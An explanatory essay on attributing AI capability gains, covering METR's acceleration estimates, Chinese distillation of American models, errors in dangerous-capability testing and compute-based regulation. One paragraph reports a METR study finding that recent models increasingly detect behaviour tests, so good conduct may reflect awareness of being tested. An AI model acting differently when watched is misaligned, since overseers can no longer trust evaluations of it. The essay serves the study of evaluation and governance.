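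METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration because the index measures tasks that are easy to verify, the old pace may have been unusually slow, and causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Programming shows the limits of verifiable tasks. According to a research note listed in METR's *Notas de investigación*, maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent AI solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. But METR may have underestimated the acceleration if the automation of further research tasks is already adding to it.

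Anthropic's employees report far larger effects. In informal polls in October, users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company equally fast. If AI makes someone 12 times as fast at half the work, and the other half is waiting for training runs, the overall speedup is only 1/(0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.8.

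Earlier figures have the same weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that 130 research staff, asked in March 2026, gave a median estimate of about a fourfold gain in productivity. It also reports that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* notes that the fourfold estimate is hard to interpret without knowing what people meant by productivity. One possible meaning is that AI helps the company as much as if every technical employee worked four hours for each hour they work now, which would be an enormous effect.

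METR's (2026) controlled experiment on AI assistance for software developers probably underestimated the benefit, because some of the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI dropped out of the sample. In November, METR piloted a design that avoids choosing among tasks by giving everyone the same eight-hour job, which was to make a fine-tuning script run faster. It randomly assigned each person one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. This design can measure how much a newer model helps with that script, but a company's pace also depends on which experiments it chooses and how many it can run.

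Forecasts depend on what caused the acceleration. If AI produced most of it, better models should speed up work on their successors, and the pace may keep rising. Thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts AI systems that improve themselves without human help less than a year away, and that progress is several months ahead of the scenario *AI 2027*. If a new training method produced most of the gain in late 2025, the pace could settle at its new level or fall back. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it is not confident in that finding and changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

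### How far Chinese progress depends on American models

How much Chinese companies rely on American models also affects whether the United States could slow its AI development without losing its lead over China. If Chinese companies would progress at the same rate on their own, a six-month American pause would use up almost all of its six-to-seven-month lead. If they rely on American models, an American slowdown would slow them too.

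ChinaTalk bases its argument on a calculation by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Leading American laboratories have access to about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, including what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have scaled with compute, that should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation lets the Chinese laboratories make up about half of that lead, or 6.5 months.

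If a lead grows with the logarithm of compute, 6.5 months corresponds to a fourfold advantage, because four is the square root of 16. Chinese laboratories therefore perform as if they had about four times as much compute as they do. Distillation could explain this residual factor, but so could more efficient training methods or chips missing from the count.

The efficiency explanation has some support. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. ChinaTalk is not convinced that efficiency explains the national gap, citing an argument by Epoch's Anson Ho that labs with little compute have no particular reason to discover better methods faster than labs with a lot, which can run more experiments. Chinese innovations also spread to American companies. These are good reasons to doubt that efficiency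 explains everything, but they don't measure how much it explains. IFP's estimate for distillation relies on scarce evidence, such as the DeepSeek-R1 experiments, and a comparison between two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model is a weak basis for estimating a national lag in months.

ChinaTalk considers two ways American laboratories could slow down. If they gave up half their compute, they would lose a quarter of 13 months, or a little over three months, by IFP's ratio. If they instead kept developing models but delayed each release by six months, Chinese laboratories would have to wait six months longer for new models to distil, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that a slowdown is more compatible with an American lead than many people think.

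But part of China's dependence is on hardware. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* also argues that Chinese companies could not keep up without American help, which, as the title suggests, includes chips. Delaying the release of American models would not affect the chip supply. Dependence can also change. ByteDance's founder told staff that distilling Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap with it and would hardly let them overtake it, according to a Chinese media account quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. If other companies reach the same conclusion and invest in their own methods, an estimate based on their past reliance will become less accurate.

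Efforts to block distillation may provide better evidence. American companies can hide a model's reasoning on a mathematics problem, but a developer who uses Claude to write software still sees which files it edits and which commands it runs. So if distillation explains much of Chinese progress, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen more in mathematics than in agentic programming.

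Estimates of the gap between open and closed models also depend on attribution. *How far behind are open models?* compares open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, with the best closed ones on 17 benchmarks. The open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Leaked questions or training aimed at the public tests could explain the difference, although the private tests may also measure different skills. Someone who trusted the public scores would estimate the American lead at about half of what the private scores suggest.

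### Mistakes in safety testing

Suppose a developer restricts access to any model that completes at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks. Its new model completes 35% with a simple scaffold, so the developer releases it without restrictions. A customer then builds a better scaffold, and the same model completes 55%. The testers had attributed the model's failures to its weights, but the simple scaffold caused some of them. A gap of 20 points is plausible, since changing the harness moved GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 36 points at maximum effort.

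Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which developers introduce protective measures at a level of ability below the one considered dangerous. Developers can use compute-equivalent gains to choose the buffer's size. In the MMLU-Pro trend described earlier, ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the logit of the score. If later improvements in elicitation are equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute, they add about 0.55, so a model that will eventually reach 50% scores about 37% today. If they are equivalent to a 20-fold increase, it scores about 26%. A buffer of a few points is too small for gains of this size. A hacking test would have a different slope, so a developer would have to measure its own.

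The risk is greatest when a company publishes a model's weights, because it can't withdraw them when somebody finds a better scaffold. A company that runs the model itself can test again and add restrictions.

Good behaviour in a test can be as misleading as a low score. In a study described in another METR research note, investigator agents explored 19 tests of behaviour and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because an environment looked fake. A model that behaves well may therefore be responding to signs that it is in a test.

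Leakage causes the opposite mistake. A model that has memorised solutions to public hacking exercises might exceed the 50% limit and still be unable to break into an unfamiliar system. The developer would then withhold a useful product unnecessarily, and its staff might take the next warning less seriously.

But a developer that wrongly blames leakage for a real gain will leave a dangerous model without safeguards. Let p be the probability that the gain is real, L the expected harm from leaving a dangerous model unprotected, and C the cost of unnecessary safeguards. Safeguards are worthwhile when:

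p × L > (1 − p) × C

If L is nine times C, the condition holds whenever p is above 10%, so a developer who is 80% sure that leakage explains the score should still restrict the model while staff test it on new tasks.

Formal frameworks don't remove the need for such judgements. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi's commentary on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, describes the policy's central principle as flexibility combined with a strong argument for safety. Anthropic presents much of that argument in risk reports that it publishes every three to six months. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. METR's criticism does not show that the risk was high.

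The safety margin in a reporting schedule depends on the pace of progress. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic now makes as much progress in six months as it did in a year before October 2025, so a schedule that was cautious then has half the safety margin now.

### Rules based on training compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need special oversight. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it.

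Such limits work well if ability comes mainly from scale. The 2026 physics model, with 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training, would fall below both. In the distillation example, it would stay below them even after fine-tuning on outputs from a competitor's model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, because the fine-tuning adds only 0.04% to its training compute. Counting post-training compute helps with very large reinforcement learning runs, but a technique that uses little compute barely changes the total, even if its effect is large. Davidson and colleagues see this as a distinctive problem for governance, because few organisations can afford to pre-train a frontier model, while many can improve an existing one, perhaps in ways that its developer did not foresee.

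A fixed compute limit also covers less over time. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability sixfold each year, a developer could match today's 10²⁵-FLOP model in two years with about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP. But if much of that efficiency appears only in large training runs, small developers will benefit less and the limit will become outdated more slowly. How often regulators need to revise a limit therefore depends on how the dispute over algorithmic progress is resolved.

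Compute still has practical advantages as a legal test. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and neither leaked questions nor a weak prompt affects the figure. It is also still a reasonable guide to general ability, since larger models did better on MMLU even after every model had the same task training. These are good reasons to use compute to decide which developers must test their models, but they don't show that every model below the limit is safe. The AI Act partly allows for this by letting the European Commission designate models below its limit on other grounds.

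### When only the ability matters

One objection to attributing capability gains is that a model's abilities create the danger, wherever they came from. If an AI agent can break into a hospital's network, the hospital is equally exposed whether the agent learned to do so from a larger training run or from another model's answers. The objection is largely right for a company deciding this week whether to restrict that agent. The company needs to know whether the ability carries over to new systems and how much it could grow with better tools, and it can test both without knowing what each part of the training contributed.

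The objection also partly applies to Anthropic's test. If progress doubles in speed, safety teams have half as long to prepare for each new level of ability, whether the cause is AI, more staff or a new training method. It would make more sense to base the urgency of safeguards on the total pace, which is easier to measure, and to use AI's contribution to judge whether the pace will rise further.

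Decisions about more than one model depend on what caused a capability gain. Suppose an agent can break into hospital networks. If cheap fine-tuning gave it that ability, other people could add the same ability to an open-weight model within weeks, and restricting one company's product would protect hospitals only briefly. If the ability required a training run that only three companies can afford, hospitals have longer to repair their networks, and regulators know which companies to contact.
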